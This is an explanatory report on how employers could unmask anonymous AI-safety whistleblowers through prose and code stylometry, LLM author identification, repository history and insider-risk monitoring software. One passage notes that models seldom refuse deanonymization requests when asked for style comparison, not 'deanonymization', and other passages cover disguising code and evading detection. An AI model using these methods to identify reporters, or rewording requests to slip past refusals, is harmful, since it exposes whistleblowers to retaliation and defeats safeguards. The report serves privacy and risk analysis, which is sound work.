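The researchers explain that their method relies mainly on what people say, though the summaries can include remarks on how somebody writes. These results therefore don't measure how well a model recognises style. The subjects were also easier to identify than a careful reporter would be, since they had publicly linked their forum accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. The system also had each subject's whole posting history, while an anonymous reporter may send one page.

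In another experiment, the researchers took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's comments into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 48.1% for users who mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets, but only 3.1% for those with one film in common. A reporter who leaves out personal details is more like the users with one film in common.

An employer has every employee's CV, so it wouldn't need LinkedIn to identify who wrote a report. If an employee writes "I saw the same mistake at my last company, a medical device maker", the employer could search its personnel files for the few people with that background.

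### Adding style measurements to a model's judgement

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests a method called SALA that does use style. It measures eleven features of a text, including average sentence length, punctuation, the share of words that appear only once, and how positive the tone is. A language model, GPT-4.1, supplies some of these measurements and adds a short description of the style. The model then compares the results for two texts, or for a text and an author's profile, and judges how likely they are to have the same author.

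The researchers ran SALA on news articles. In one set of tests, they looked for articles by particular journalists in a collection where half the articles came from other people. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Journalists sought | Sample articles for each | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.595 |
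| 10 | 500 | 0.363 |

The measurements made a real difference. Without them, GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 with 500 samples and one journalist. With only a few samples and no measurements, it kept concluding that two articles differed in style even though both were formal news writing. Safety reports are formal too, so an employer that asked an older model to compare two documents without measurements might get an equally useless answer.

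SALA did much worse without a list of targets to choose from. Its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles, and its top three included the author for 15.6%. Even these results depended on a database of authors and their past articles, which produced a preliminary list of 20 candidates that included the true author 78.1% of the time. When the agent had to find candidates by web search and from the model's own knowledge, the list included the author only 1.2% of the time, and the full method identified nobody.

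An employer already has the equivalent of that database. Zhang and Zhang found that accuracy stopped improving at around 300 samples per author, and an office worker who sends 30 messages a day writes that many in two weeks. However, most of those messages are far shorter than a news article. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so a current model given the same measurements might do considerably better.

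### Recognising a writer without samples

Current models can sometimes name an author without being given samples of the person's writing, because they learned that writing during training. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave unpublished drafts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model named her from 125 words of a political column and from a similar length of a school progress report, a kind of writing she had never published. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She got the same result on a friend's computer and through the programming interface, so the model probably didn't take her name from her account.

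Others repeated the test with mixed results. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book, although the book may have been in the model's training data. Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), needed 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 of another. So 150 words is closer to the best case than a general threshold.

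When Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, the model couldn't identify them. It instead named other people from the same social circle, including Piper. She suspects that friends pick up one another's phrasing. If so, colleagues probably do too, and a model could wrongly name the best-known writer on a team as the author of a report.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports a much larger test. One of the researchers had helped run ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that the conference never made public. Given only one review, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. For 2,000 of the reviews, the researchers also gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and accuracy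 rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so only 84% of these reviews were by someone on it. The model was right about roughly nine in ten of those.

Success depended almost entirely on the model's existing familiarity with the person. The model rated its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with over 500 posts in a community in the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there.

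Weaker models can recall little about how particular authors write. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open models only a text and a list of candidate names. The best model chose correctly 43.3% of the time with three candidates, compared with 33% for guessing, and 8.0% of the time with 15 candidates, compared with 7% for guessing.

AI company researchers are unusually exposed to this kind of identification because many of them publish papers and blog posts, and they review for the same conferences as the people in the ICML test. An operations manager at the same company may have published nothing, and a model working from memory would probably fail to name them. But asking a model whether it knows the manager is not a reliable way to check. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as a very minor online writer.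 Claude gave no sign of knowing him when he asked, yet it reliably named him from his prose.

Safeguards in AI models are unlikely to stop an employer from identifying a report's author. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 refused under 2% of requests made through the programming interface that companies use. Zhang and Zhang found that models usually rejected only blunt requests to "deanonymize" an author, and often complied when asked to compare a text with the style of known authors. A company that trains its own models can also remove the refusals.

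### When the suspects are colleagues

None of the studies cited here tests real anonymous workplace reports. The ICML reviews are the closest match, since they are formal, technical and critical, and the reviewers expected to stay anonymous. But the reviewers worked across the whole of machine learning, so a review's subject could rule out most of them. If an employer has already used access logs to list the people who knew about one failed test, the report's subject will not narrow that list further.

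Desai and colleagues tried to separate subject from style using 34 recent papers about language technology. Claude Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 76% of the time when given the full text. When given only the title and abstract and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem, it named an author 53% of the time. A good part of the model's success may therefore come from associating researchers with topics, which helps much less in choosing between teammates.

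In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the correct author first 42% of the time. Twenty human researchers did so 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, so the comparison with humans exaggerates how well the model did.

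The model's shortlists are more useful because the researchers varied how similar the five candidates were. A random shortlist of the same length would also sometimes include the author.

| The other four candidates | Average shortlist | Author on the shortlist | Expected from a random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from unrelated fields | 1.82 people | 84% | 36% |
| Experts on similar topics | 1.95 people | 62% | 39% |
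| Experts with closely overlapping work | 2.78 people | 51% | 56% |

When the candidates were most similar, the model's shortlist was no better than a random one of the same length. The model had only a title and abstract to work from, and newer models are much stronger, but the pattern suggests that an employer would struggle to identify which member of a team wrote a report.

Style-based methods have a similar weakness. In a Reddit experiment that Wang describes, a model judged whether two texts had the same author. Its AUC is the chance that it scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair, so random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.79 when the different authors could come from anywhere on the site, but dropped to 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

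However, identifying the author is easier when there are few suspects. One method based on three-character sequences was about 80% accurate with two candidates and 11% with 145. A company that uses its logs to narrow the list before comparing writing styles therefore has a better chance than one that compares the report with all its staff, provided the true author is still on the list.

Someone could also write a report in a colleague's style so that the colleague is blamed for it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only a username and the name of a community. The same model then attributed at least one of two imitations to the target for 45% of the users it was very familiar with and had identified from real comments.

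### How much text a report provides

Short reports are hard to attribute because the word counts being compared are small. In the example of Ana and Ben, the report used "but" six times per 1,000 words. If the report were 300 words long, that would be about two uses, and one more would raise the rate by 3.3 per 1,000. That increase is over three standard deviations, more than the difference between Ana and Ben on that word.

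The amount of text needed to identify an author depends on the method and the task. One study in Wang's survey found that reliably attributing English novels took at least about 5,000 words, and that over 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words. Deciding whether two texts share an author can take less text. On a German benchmark for that task, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900 words.

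Research on short messages shows that an author is easier to identify from several messages than from one. *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (2020) describes an experiment with 20 people and over 500 sample messages from each. The method was about 88% accurate when given 20 new messages from one person, and about 41% accurate when given only one. Each time a reporter answers a follow-up question through an anonymous inbox, the answer adds to the text available for this kind of analysis.

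Frontier models also do better with more text, although they can succeed with less than classical methods need. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of recent short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. In a set of unpublished peer reviews, it named the author of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write, though only two people had written the summaries.

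### Comparing a formal report with everyday writing

Employers have plenty of samples of their employees' writing, but most are chat messages and emails. People write differently in a chat channel than in a complaint to a regulator, so comparing the two can fail to identify the author or point to the wrong person.

Researchers have studied corporate email mainly through the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The archive became public during the investigations that followed. It covers about 150 employees, but most of the messages come from a much smaller group, and many are short. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) uses the archive to train a separate classifier for each sender to catch impostors. *A framework for securing email entrances and mitigating phishing impersonation attacks* (2023) reports that in earlier work by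 Abbasi and Chen, which used Enron emails along with online comments, forum posts and chats, accuracy fell as the number of authors grew. These studies show that business email contains usable evidence of who wrote it, but they compare emails with other emails, while an employer would have to compare emails with a report.

Wang's survey has several tests of that kind of change:

- In a study of 21 students who each wrote in six genres on six topics, accuracy was 94% when the test texts were on a new topic and 82% when they were in a new genre.
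- A method based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers changed which fictional world each author of fan fiction was writing about. It had partly learned the worlds instead of the authors.
- In a 2023 competition that asked whether texts of different types, such as an email and an interview, had the same author, one system's AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

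The way people enter text also affects their writing style. When 18 people typed new essays into a web browser, 12 of 15 common style features differed from those in their earlier formal writing. Their sentences were shorter and their vocabulary simpler. Many hotlines use a web form, so the style of a report may not closely resemble that of the same employee's memos.

An employer can partly correct for this if it has design documents, incident reviews or performance appraisals, which are closer to a safety report than chat is. Recent samples also help, because a person's style changes over the years. So do samples on a mixture of subjects. In a study that Wang cites, methods trained on several topics beat those trained on one in all 24 comparisons, with the same number of samples per author. But formal company documents often have several authors, and a style profile built from a document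 that five people edited doesn't describe any of them.

### Reports that AI has edited

Many employees now use AI to tidy their prose, which changes the report and may also change the samples. Light editing seems to leave most of an author's style in place. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI-written text differs consistently from human writing, while AI editing changes human text only slightly on the same measures. That study didn't test whether the original author was still identifiable. Another study in Wang's survey tested this on blogs and found that a grammar corrector reduced one method's accuracy by 15 percentage points, while heavy rewriting by a language model reduced it by 66.5 points.

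Full AI drafting hides the author even better. The models that Desai and colleagues tested correctly named the reviewer only 1–4% of the time when a detector had labelled the peer review as AI-generated. But Wang notes that people who rework an AI draft put some of their own style back. Their ordinary style can be fairly distinctive. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), the best style model matched unassisted writing to the right person among 81 in 45% of cases, and ranked that person in its top eight in 83%.

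AI editing could also make the employer's writing samples less useful. If half a team drafts its emails with the same assistant, comparing the team's emails with a report may partly measure who uses the assistant.

A report's subject can identify its author even after the style has been changed. The researchers who tested AI rewriting on blogs repeated the experiment on Reuters news stories, where each journalist covered a fixed beat. Heavy rewriting did not significantly reduce the accuracy of identifying the journalists, because the topic still showed who had written each story. An employee who is the only person working on a particular safety test could be identified in the same way.

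## Identifying programmers from code and commit history

Some safety reports contain code. An engineer might attach a script that reproduces a failure and its output, or paste in a few lines of the company's software. Another might send no code but describe a fault in a program that only a few people have worked on.

The employer can look for who wrote the code or who had reason to know about it, and these are often different people. If someone leaks ten lines of the company's safety filter, the company can find those lines in its repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history, and see who wrote them. But the leaker could be anyone who had read the file. Comparing coding styles is mainly useful for a script that the reporter wrote privately. If the report describes a fault in words, there is no coding style to measure, so what matters is who had reason to know about the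 fault.

A script's output can identify a programmer without any comparison of coding styles. Programs often print the paths of the files they use, and a path that begins "/home/jdoe" includes an account name.

### How code shows who wrote it

These two Python functions both count the failed tests in a list:

```python
def count_failed(results):
    total = 0
    for result in results:
        if result == "fail":
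            total += 1
    return total

def nFail(r): return len([x for x in r if x=="fail"])
```

Code stylometry measures such differences. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you!*, sort them into three groups:

- layout, such as indentation, spacing and the placement of brackets;
- lexical features, such as the names of variables and the choice of keywords and data types;
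- syntactic features, which come from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together.

In the first function, the tree has a loop that contains a condition, which contains an addition. In the second, it has a list inside a function call. Formatting tools can remove most layout differences, but reformatting the code or renaming its variables doesn't change the tree.

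Software counts these features, as it does for prose, and trains a classifier on code by known authors. The classifier is often a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote for an author. The share of votes an author gets serves as the classifier's confidence.

In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported that their classifier picked a program's author out of 1,600 programmers 92.8% of the time, according to *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2021). The programs came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so the classifier couldn't identify people by what they worked on. But each program was complete and had a single author, which is unusual for code at a company.

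### Small fragments and pooling

In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) start with an employer that wants to know whether its staff contributed anonymously to an open-source project. They collected C++ code from GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, and used the "git blame" command, which shows who last changed each line, to split shared files into pieces that were each written by one person. Their dataset covered 106 programmers with at least 150 pieces each. The pieces averaged only 4.9 lines.

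The classifier identified the right programmer for about 73% of single pieces of code. When the researchers averaged its confidence over several pieces that they knew came from the same account, accuracy rose to 95% with two pieces and 99% with 15.

Pooling works because the classifier's mistakes tend to be scattered. Suppose Ana wrote three fragments, and the classifier gives these invented confidences:

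| Fragment | Ana | Ben | Carl | The other 103 programmers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Second | 15% | 25% | 5% | 55% |
| Third | 30% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Average | 25% | 13% | 10% | 52% |

The classifier gets the second fragment wrong, but Ana still has the highest average confidence. Dauber and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the classifier was wrong, it usually assigned low confidence to many people, so a few correct answers easily outweighed the mistake.

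An employer trying to identify a programmer from one anonymous attachment has little code to combine. The employer could split a 60-line script into a dozen pieces, but they would all come from one file with one purpose. In a test with 15 programmers, merging neighbouring pieces improved accuracy much less than merging pieces from across a programmer's work. A second script from the same anonymous inbox would help the employer more than splitting the first.

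Very short code fragments are hard to attribute reliably. Dauber and colleagues' classifier misidentified the programmer for 43% of one-line fragments. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven code models on work by 463 developers. They concluded that snippets under 200 tokens (names, keywords and symbols), or perhaps 20 lines, carry too little information about style.

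Ignoring weak matches helps with code too. In Dauber and colleagues' main test, nearly 95% of the answers on which at least half the classifier's trees agreed were correct, though this rule also discarded many correct answers. Setting a threshold that excludes people who aren't on the suspect list is harder. In a first experiment, the classifier never assigned more than 23% confidence to code by outsiders, but later experiments suggested that this result was specific to the programmers tested.

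### Programmers who work on the same project

Bogomolov and colleagues built two classifiers to identify who wrote a piece of code and tested them on 40 Java projects, each by a different developer. Both were about 98% accurate, but a classifier could do well on this test by recognising the project instead of the developer's style. The researchers call the setting in which code is written the "work context", which includes the subject of the software, its naming conventions and the tools its developers use.

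They then studied IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool that JetBrains develops partly in public. The project's history contained about 270,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, by 500 developers between 2004 and 2020. The researchers selected the 21 developers who had each written at least 10,000 methods (small named units of code). They trained the classifiers on some folders and tested them on others. The better classifier was 48% accurate when the training and test code could come from neighbouring folders, and 22% accurate when the two had to come from distant parts of the project. Random guessing among 21 people would be right about 5% of the time.

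Accuracy also fell with time. A classifier trained on a developer's early code did less than a third as well on the latest code, although some of that drop may reflect changes in the project itself.

Identifying who wrote an anonymous script is more like these harder tests. An engineer who normally maintains a data pipeline but writes one script to show that a safety check fails is working outside their usual context, and the other suspects probably follow the same style guide. Still, 22% is more than four times chance, and each test item was only a single method, so a longer script could reveal more.

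General-purpose language models need far less preparation. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave models one sample of code from each of 500 C++ programmers and asked who had written a new piece. The list was too long for one request, so the model picked the closest match from each group of up to 12 candidates, then compared the winners in the same way until one person remained. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the true author got through the first round 92% of the time, the second 79% and the last 65%. The same approach identified the true author 68.7% of the time among 686 Java programmers.

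These models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. However, all the code came from repositories with a single contributor, so the models may again have partly recognised the project rather than the programmer. The tournament method also always selects a candidate, even if the true author is not among them.

*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviewed 47 studies from 2012 to 2025. Most were closed-set, meaning the true author was always among the candidates, and 25 used Google Code Jam. Only two dealt solely with verification, which asks whether a given suspect wrote the code. Almost none used code that several people had written together. High published accuracies are therefore weak evidence that an employer could pick one engineer out of a team.

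Six of the studies added data on how programmers work, such as keystrokes, editing sequences or commit histories. Horváth and colleagues report that timing data can help distinguish people with similar styles or attribute short fragments. Employers may already have this data, but researchers rarely do because it is hard to collect and raises privacy concerns.

### What a repository records

The history of a repository is usually a better guide than style to who knew about a fault.

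| Record | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The name, email address, date and time attached to a change | Programmers can set the name and address themselves |
| Line history ("git blame") | The last person to change each line | That person may only have reformatted it |
| Code review | Who commented on a change or approved it | Some reviewers approve changes they have barely read |
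| Issue thread | Who discussed a fault | People who only read the thread may leave no trace |
| Clone log | Which accounts copied the repository, and when | A copy includes files the person never opened, and automated systems make copies too |

One developer can also appear under several names and email addresses. Bogomolov and colleagues had to contact developers to settle the doubtful cases, but an employer could usually check its staff directory.

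Suppose a report reveals that a company's testing software silently skips any safety test that takes over a minute. The history shows that four people edited that part of the code, three reviewed the changes and nine discussed the problem in an issue thread. That makes 11 people in all, since some did more than one of these. Another 400 have copied the repository. The 11 are the obvious suspects, but any of the 400 could have noticed the fault, and reading the files in their own copy adds no entry to the server's log.

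The 11 include both an engineer who raised the fault in the issue thread before reporting it anonymously and a colleague who complained there but never reported anything.

A quoted code fragment can narrow the 400 possible sources. A repository keeps every saved version of a file, and the quoted lines may match only the version that was current from Tuesday to Thursday. If 35 people downloaded the code in those three days, they become the most likely sources. Quoting a figure from an early draft carries the same risk. Renaming the variables won't help if the fragment's logic still matches only one version. But the company can't rule out everyone else, because people who copied the repository later also received its history and could have found the old version there.

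### Code written with an AI assistant

Several recent studies identify which model wrote a piece of code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five models wrote a C program. *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributed code in four programming languages to one of four models. Neither study tests whether the person who asked for the code can still be identified, so the risk to someone who files a safety report is uncertain.

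If an AI assistant wrote the whole script, the script's layout, names and structure probably come mostly from the model. As with AI-drafted emails, the employer's samples may partly show which model each engineer uses. Teammates who use the same model would be harder to tell apart, while the only engineer using an unusual model could become easier to identify.

AI coding assistants seem to be making code more uniform. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that repositories whose commit messages mentioned AI models used longer names and followed each language's common naming patterns more often. *code_transformed* (2025) found a decline in single-letter variable names on GitHub, and most models also avoid such names. Both results are correlations, so something else may have caused them.

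AI coding assistants also leave traces of their own. *AgenTag* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Of 6,618 supposedly written by humans, 334 (5%) contained explicit evidence of AI authorship, such as a line naming a tool as co-author or a link to the session in which it wrote the code. Even without such markers, three coding agents, Codex, Copilot and Devin, were easy to identify from their habits. Identifying the agent only narrows the suspects to its users, but a session link left in a script could lead an employer that controls the account to the conversation itself.

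The employer may not need the link if the reporter writes the script with the company's own assistant and the company stores those conversations, because it can search them for the same code. The assistant would disguise the reporter's style but also create a record of the script under their name.

### Disguising code

Horlboge and colleagues tested several ways to hide a programmer's style. They used 240 C programs by 30 contestants who had all solved the same eight problems, and first removed comments and layout differences. One method used fixed rules to normalise names, data types and control structures, and another imitated other programmers' styles. They also tried two obfuscators, Stunnix and Tigress, which make code hard for people to read without changing what it does.

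They first tested a classifier that knew nothing about the disguise. Then they let it adapt, as an employer could. The employer would guess which tool the reporter had used, run it on code by every suspect, and retrain the classifier on the results. These are the figures for the random forest, the more accurate of their two classifiers after adapting:

| Disguise | Accuracy before adapting | Accuracy after adapting |
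|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | – |
| Normalising | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Imitating others | 11.7% | 68.8% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% |

Tigress initially reduced the classifier to guessing (1 in 30, or 3.3%), but after the classifier was adapted, it identified about a quarter of the programs. The figures for normalising and imitation after adaptation come from a mixture of disguised and original programs, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. If the classifier still identified 68.8% of the originals, it identified about 38% of the normalised programs, which is far worse than for undisguised code but still 11 times better than chance.

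Obfuscation left clues in the program's text, the libraries it used and its overall structure. When the researchers used the classifier to find these clues and removed them from Tigress's output, the classifier's accuracy fell to 7.1%. Someone making a safety report can't do this without knowing how the employer's classifier works.

A programmer can fool a classifier and still be identified. If Ana disguises her code and the classifier ranks Ben first and her second, its top guess is wrong, but an investigator who checks the top two names will still find her.

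Horlboge and colleagues prove that no tool can guarantee anonymity for every program against every method of attribution. They call a program k-anonymous if a method assigns exactly the same confidence to the true author as to at least k − 1 other people. If a tool could achieve this for any program and any method, it would have to turn two programs that do the same thing but have different authors into identical text, because someone could build a method that used any remaining difference to tell the authors apart. The tool must also preserve what each program does, so its outputs would differ for programs that do different things. Comparing the tool's outputs would therefore reveal whether any two programs do the same thing, which no general procedure can decide.

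Despite the proof, a reporter may still be able to hide the authorship of one short script from one employer. They could ask a language model to rewrite it, but there is little evidence that this works. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten Java samples in several ways, including translating them into C++ and back. They found it difficult to keep the code working, though current models would probably do better. Their classifier had learned to recognise repositories, so fooling it would not prove that the rewriting hid the programmer's identity.

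Disguising code can also make the report less useful. A regulator can't easily check a script that Tigress has scrambled, and a rewritten script that no longer reproduces the fault may discredit the reporter. If the recipient can run its own tests, the reporter could leave out the script and describe the inputs, the expected result and the actual result. The employer would then have no code to compare, but it could still look up who had worked on the fault.

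## Insider-risk software and what it flags

Insider-risk software scores employees' activity for signs of data theft, leaks or policy violations. It may flag a worker who is still collecting evidence and hasn't contacted anyone, whereas an employer can trace an anonymous report only after it appears.

The process usually has five steps:

1. Collect records from email, chat, file storage, browsers, printers, laptops and door badges, and sometimes from the HR system.
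2. Build a baseline of what is normal for each person and for their peers, such as people in the same team.
3. Score each person's departures from the baseline, along with any breaches of fixed rules.
4. Raise an alert when a score passes a threshold.
5. Have an analyst dismiss the alert or open a case on the person.

Suppose an engineer usually downloads 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, while her teammates average 25, with a standard deviation of 15. If she downloads 90 files one evening, she is 7 standard deviations above her own average and 4.3 above her team's. The software might add points for the late hour and for copying the files to a memory stick. The score measures only how unusual her activity was. She could be stealing the files, preparing a safety report or starting a new project.

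### What triggers scoring in Microsoft Purview

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management works with the Microsoft 365 software that many employers already have. In *Employees as Risks*, a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, Christl (2024) explains that Purview compares a person's activity with that of their peers over the past 30 days. It also looks for sequences of two or more risky actions, and for "cumulative exfiltration", where somebody gradually gathers and shares confidential files. Spreading downloads over several weeks may therefore not prevent an alert.

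Employers set up Purview by choosing from policy templates. According to Microsoft, a policy doesn't evaluate a person's activity until a triggering event occurs, unless the employer adds that person manually.

| Template | What starts the scoring |
|---|---|
| Data theft by departing users | A resignation or termination date from the HR system, or deletion of the person's account |
| Data leaks | A serious alert from software that guards sensitive data, or another sign of data leaving the company |
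| Data leaks by priority users | The same events, for people the employer has listed because of their position, access or risk history |
| Data leaks by risky users | A poor performance review, a performance improvement plan, a change in job level, or messages that may be threatening, harassing or discriminatory |
| Security policy violations | Unwanted software, or an attempt to evade security controls |

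Other templates cover web browsing, AI tools and patient records. The "risky users" template used to have a blunter name. Example screens in Christl's study show policies called "disgruntled users data leak", and Microsoft's list of prerequisites still includes "disgruntlement indicators". Microsoft says the stress of a poor review or a demotion can make some people behave in ways they normally wouldn't, but that most don't respond maliciously.

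This template is a particular problem for safety reporters because arguing with a manager about a safety test can lead to a poor review, which can start the scoring. The manager doesn't need access to Purview, or even to know that the company uses it.

Investigators can also look at people who haven't triggered anything. Purview's user activity reports show what a chosen person did over a set period, without first assigning that person to a policy. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a feature that gives analysts who use its other security products a summary of a user's risky activity. The copy of the notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* describes the summaries as covering "every user", though an administrator has to switch the feature on.

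An analyst who opens a case can see a timeline of the person's activity and read the files and emails linked to the alerts. Some employers also record the person's screen. The analyst can then pass the case to eDiscovery, a Microsoft tool for searching and preserving a company's messages and documents.

### Why collecting evidence looks like theft

Suppose Maya, an engineer at an AI company, believes her team misreported a safety test. Almost everything she does to prepare a report could raise her insider-risk score.

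| What Maya does | How insider-risk software may treat it |
|---|---|
| Complains to her manager and later gets a poor review | An employment stressor |
| Saves 40 test results that she would normally read one at a time | Downloads above her usual level |
| Works at night, when nobody can see her screen | Activity at unusual hours |
| Prints some results and emails others to her personal account | Data leaving the company |
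| Resigns | The trigger for a departing-user policy |

A safety complaint alone probably wouldn't trigger Purview's standard template, which flags threatening, harassing or discriminatory messages. But Christl found that employers can train their own classifiers on samples of the text they want to detect. An employer could use that feature to find staff who complain about safety.

These alerts correctly show that Maya is moving confidential documents out of the company, but the software doesn't record her reasons. OpenAI's ban on removing documents has an exception for cases where the law protects the employee, but nobody can tell from the logs whether it applies. If Maya described the results from memory instead of taking documents, she would trigger fewer alerts, although her report would be harder to verify.

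### The security case

AI companies have strong reasons to use this software. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them gets a product that was enormously expensive to develop, possibly without the safeguards the company built around it. The alleged bugging at OpenAI suggests that spying is a concern too. An employee who worries about AI safety may well want their employer to watch for people copying its models.

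*INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) cites an estimate that insider incidents cost each organisation $17.4 million a year. The estimate comes from the Ponemon Institute and deserves some caution, because the 2025 edition is on the website of DTEX, which sells insider-risk software.

Simple rules can miss data theft that is spread over several days. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company to test detection systems. The simulated thief copies files one day, compresses them the next and moves the archive to cloud storage or removable media on the third. Any one of these actions could be routine, so software or an analyst has to connect them to detect the theft.

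Security is a stronger reason to monitor some records than others. An employer could monitor only the few people who can open the model files, or only movements of those files. That would catch some of the most damaging thefts without monitoring most people who save a test result or a meeting note. Purview and similar products let employers limit monitoring to a small group or extend it to the whole workforce.

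### Cracked Labs' critique

Christl accepts that organisations must protect themselves against data loss and cyberattacks, and that the law sometimes requires it, but objects to how much the software collects and how many purposes it serves. One system can look for spies, bribery, bad language and visits to unsuitable websites, and combine what it finds into a risk score. Christl compares this to predictive policing, because the software singles out people who might do something wrong as well as people who have.

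The most relevant evidence for safety reporters is a 2017 presentation by the security company Forcepoint, which listed "internal activists" who leak information to journalists among the insider threats that employers face, along with careless staff and data thieves. Amazon showed similar concerns in 2020, when it advertised for an intelligence analyst to work on topics including "labor organizing threats against the company". It removed the advertisement after Christl drew attention to it, and published another without the most problematic phrases.

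Christl also criticises the way Microsoft encourages monitoring through Purview's compliance score. Setting up the insider-risk system can raise an organisation's score by up to 12 points, so a manager who wants a better score has a reason to turn on monitoring that the company may not need.

The study relies mainly on manuals, training videos and marketing material, so it provides good evidence of what employers can do with these products but little evidence of how many use them against reporters or union organisers. The research on Forcepoint also covers products only up to late 2023.

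### How well detectors perform in tests

Companies rarely publish their security logs, so researchers mostly use synthetic data. The best-known example is Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset. Release 4.2 covers 1,000 simulated employees over about 18 months. Experts added 7,316 abnormal actions to the records of 70 of them. The release contains almost 33 million actions in total, with one abnormal action for every 4,478 normal ones.

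In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify log entries as normal or malicious. On release 4.2, their system caught 98.7% of malicious entries and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal ones. Of all the entries it flagged, 93.3% were malicious.

However, the researchers had limited the number of normal entries in the test. Their figures imply about three normal entries for each malicious one. If the same error rates applied to the full dataset, precision would be:

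0.987 / (0.987 + 0.022 × 4,478) ≈ 1%

That would mean about 100 false alarms for every correct one. The researchers also tuned their prompts on 4,000 entries from the same release, which may have improved the results.

Li and colleagues deployed RedChronos at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Using past logs, they estimated that it reduced the number of log samples security staff had to analyse by about 90%. This figure doesn't measure how many insider threats the system missed or how many innocent employees it flagged. For serious incidents, the system can also cut off an employee's access to the internal network before a person reviews the case, so someone reporting a safety problem could lose access to the evidence.

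Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tried to reduce false alarms by requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming an alert. They tested this on 252 of the CERT users over 501 days. (They describe CERT as real enterprise data, but it is synthetic.)

| | Rule-based system | System requiring several kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 79.72 | 6.32 |
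| Share of insiders caught | 100% | 81% |
| Share of flagged people who were insiders | 33% | 58% |

The improvement is large, but the improved system still flagged many innocent people. The percentages fit a group of 70 insiders and 182 innocent users, in which the system flagged 57 insiders and 42 innocent users. On those figures, it flagged nearly a quarter of the innocent users at some point during the 501 days.

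Requiring several kinds of evidence protects somebody who only worked late, but it does less for a reporter like Maya, who also downloaded an unusual number of files and emailed some of them outside the company.

In a separate experiment, Kausar and colleagues trained a classifier to spot suspicious messages in Enron email, then tested it on 2,000 synthetic emails about running facilities. It flagged none of them at its original threshold and all of them at a much lower one. Training on the new type of email fixed most of the problem. An employer that uses a classifier built from another company's messages may get similarly useless results until it retrains the classifier.

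Flynt's benchmark, released in March 2026, tests whether language models can both sort log entries and investigate people. It has 2,904 records from 51 simulated days, and 96.4% of the records are noise. Three employees count as threats. Jordan carelessly puts a password or similar credential into shared code, Jax steals data, and Tasha is "disgruntled". The main results cover only Jax and Tasha, because the pipeline required at least two warning signs and Jordan produced only one.

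Ten models first examined records from before any of the three had done anything wrong. The best models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, or 2.1%. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of them, or 81.3%. All ten models later identified both Jax and Tasha.

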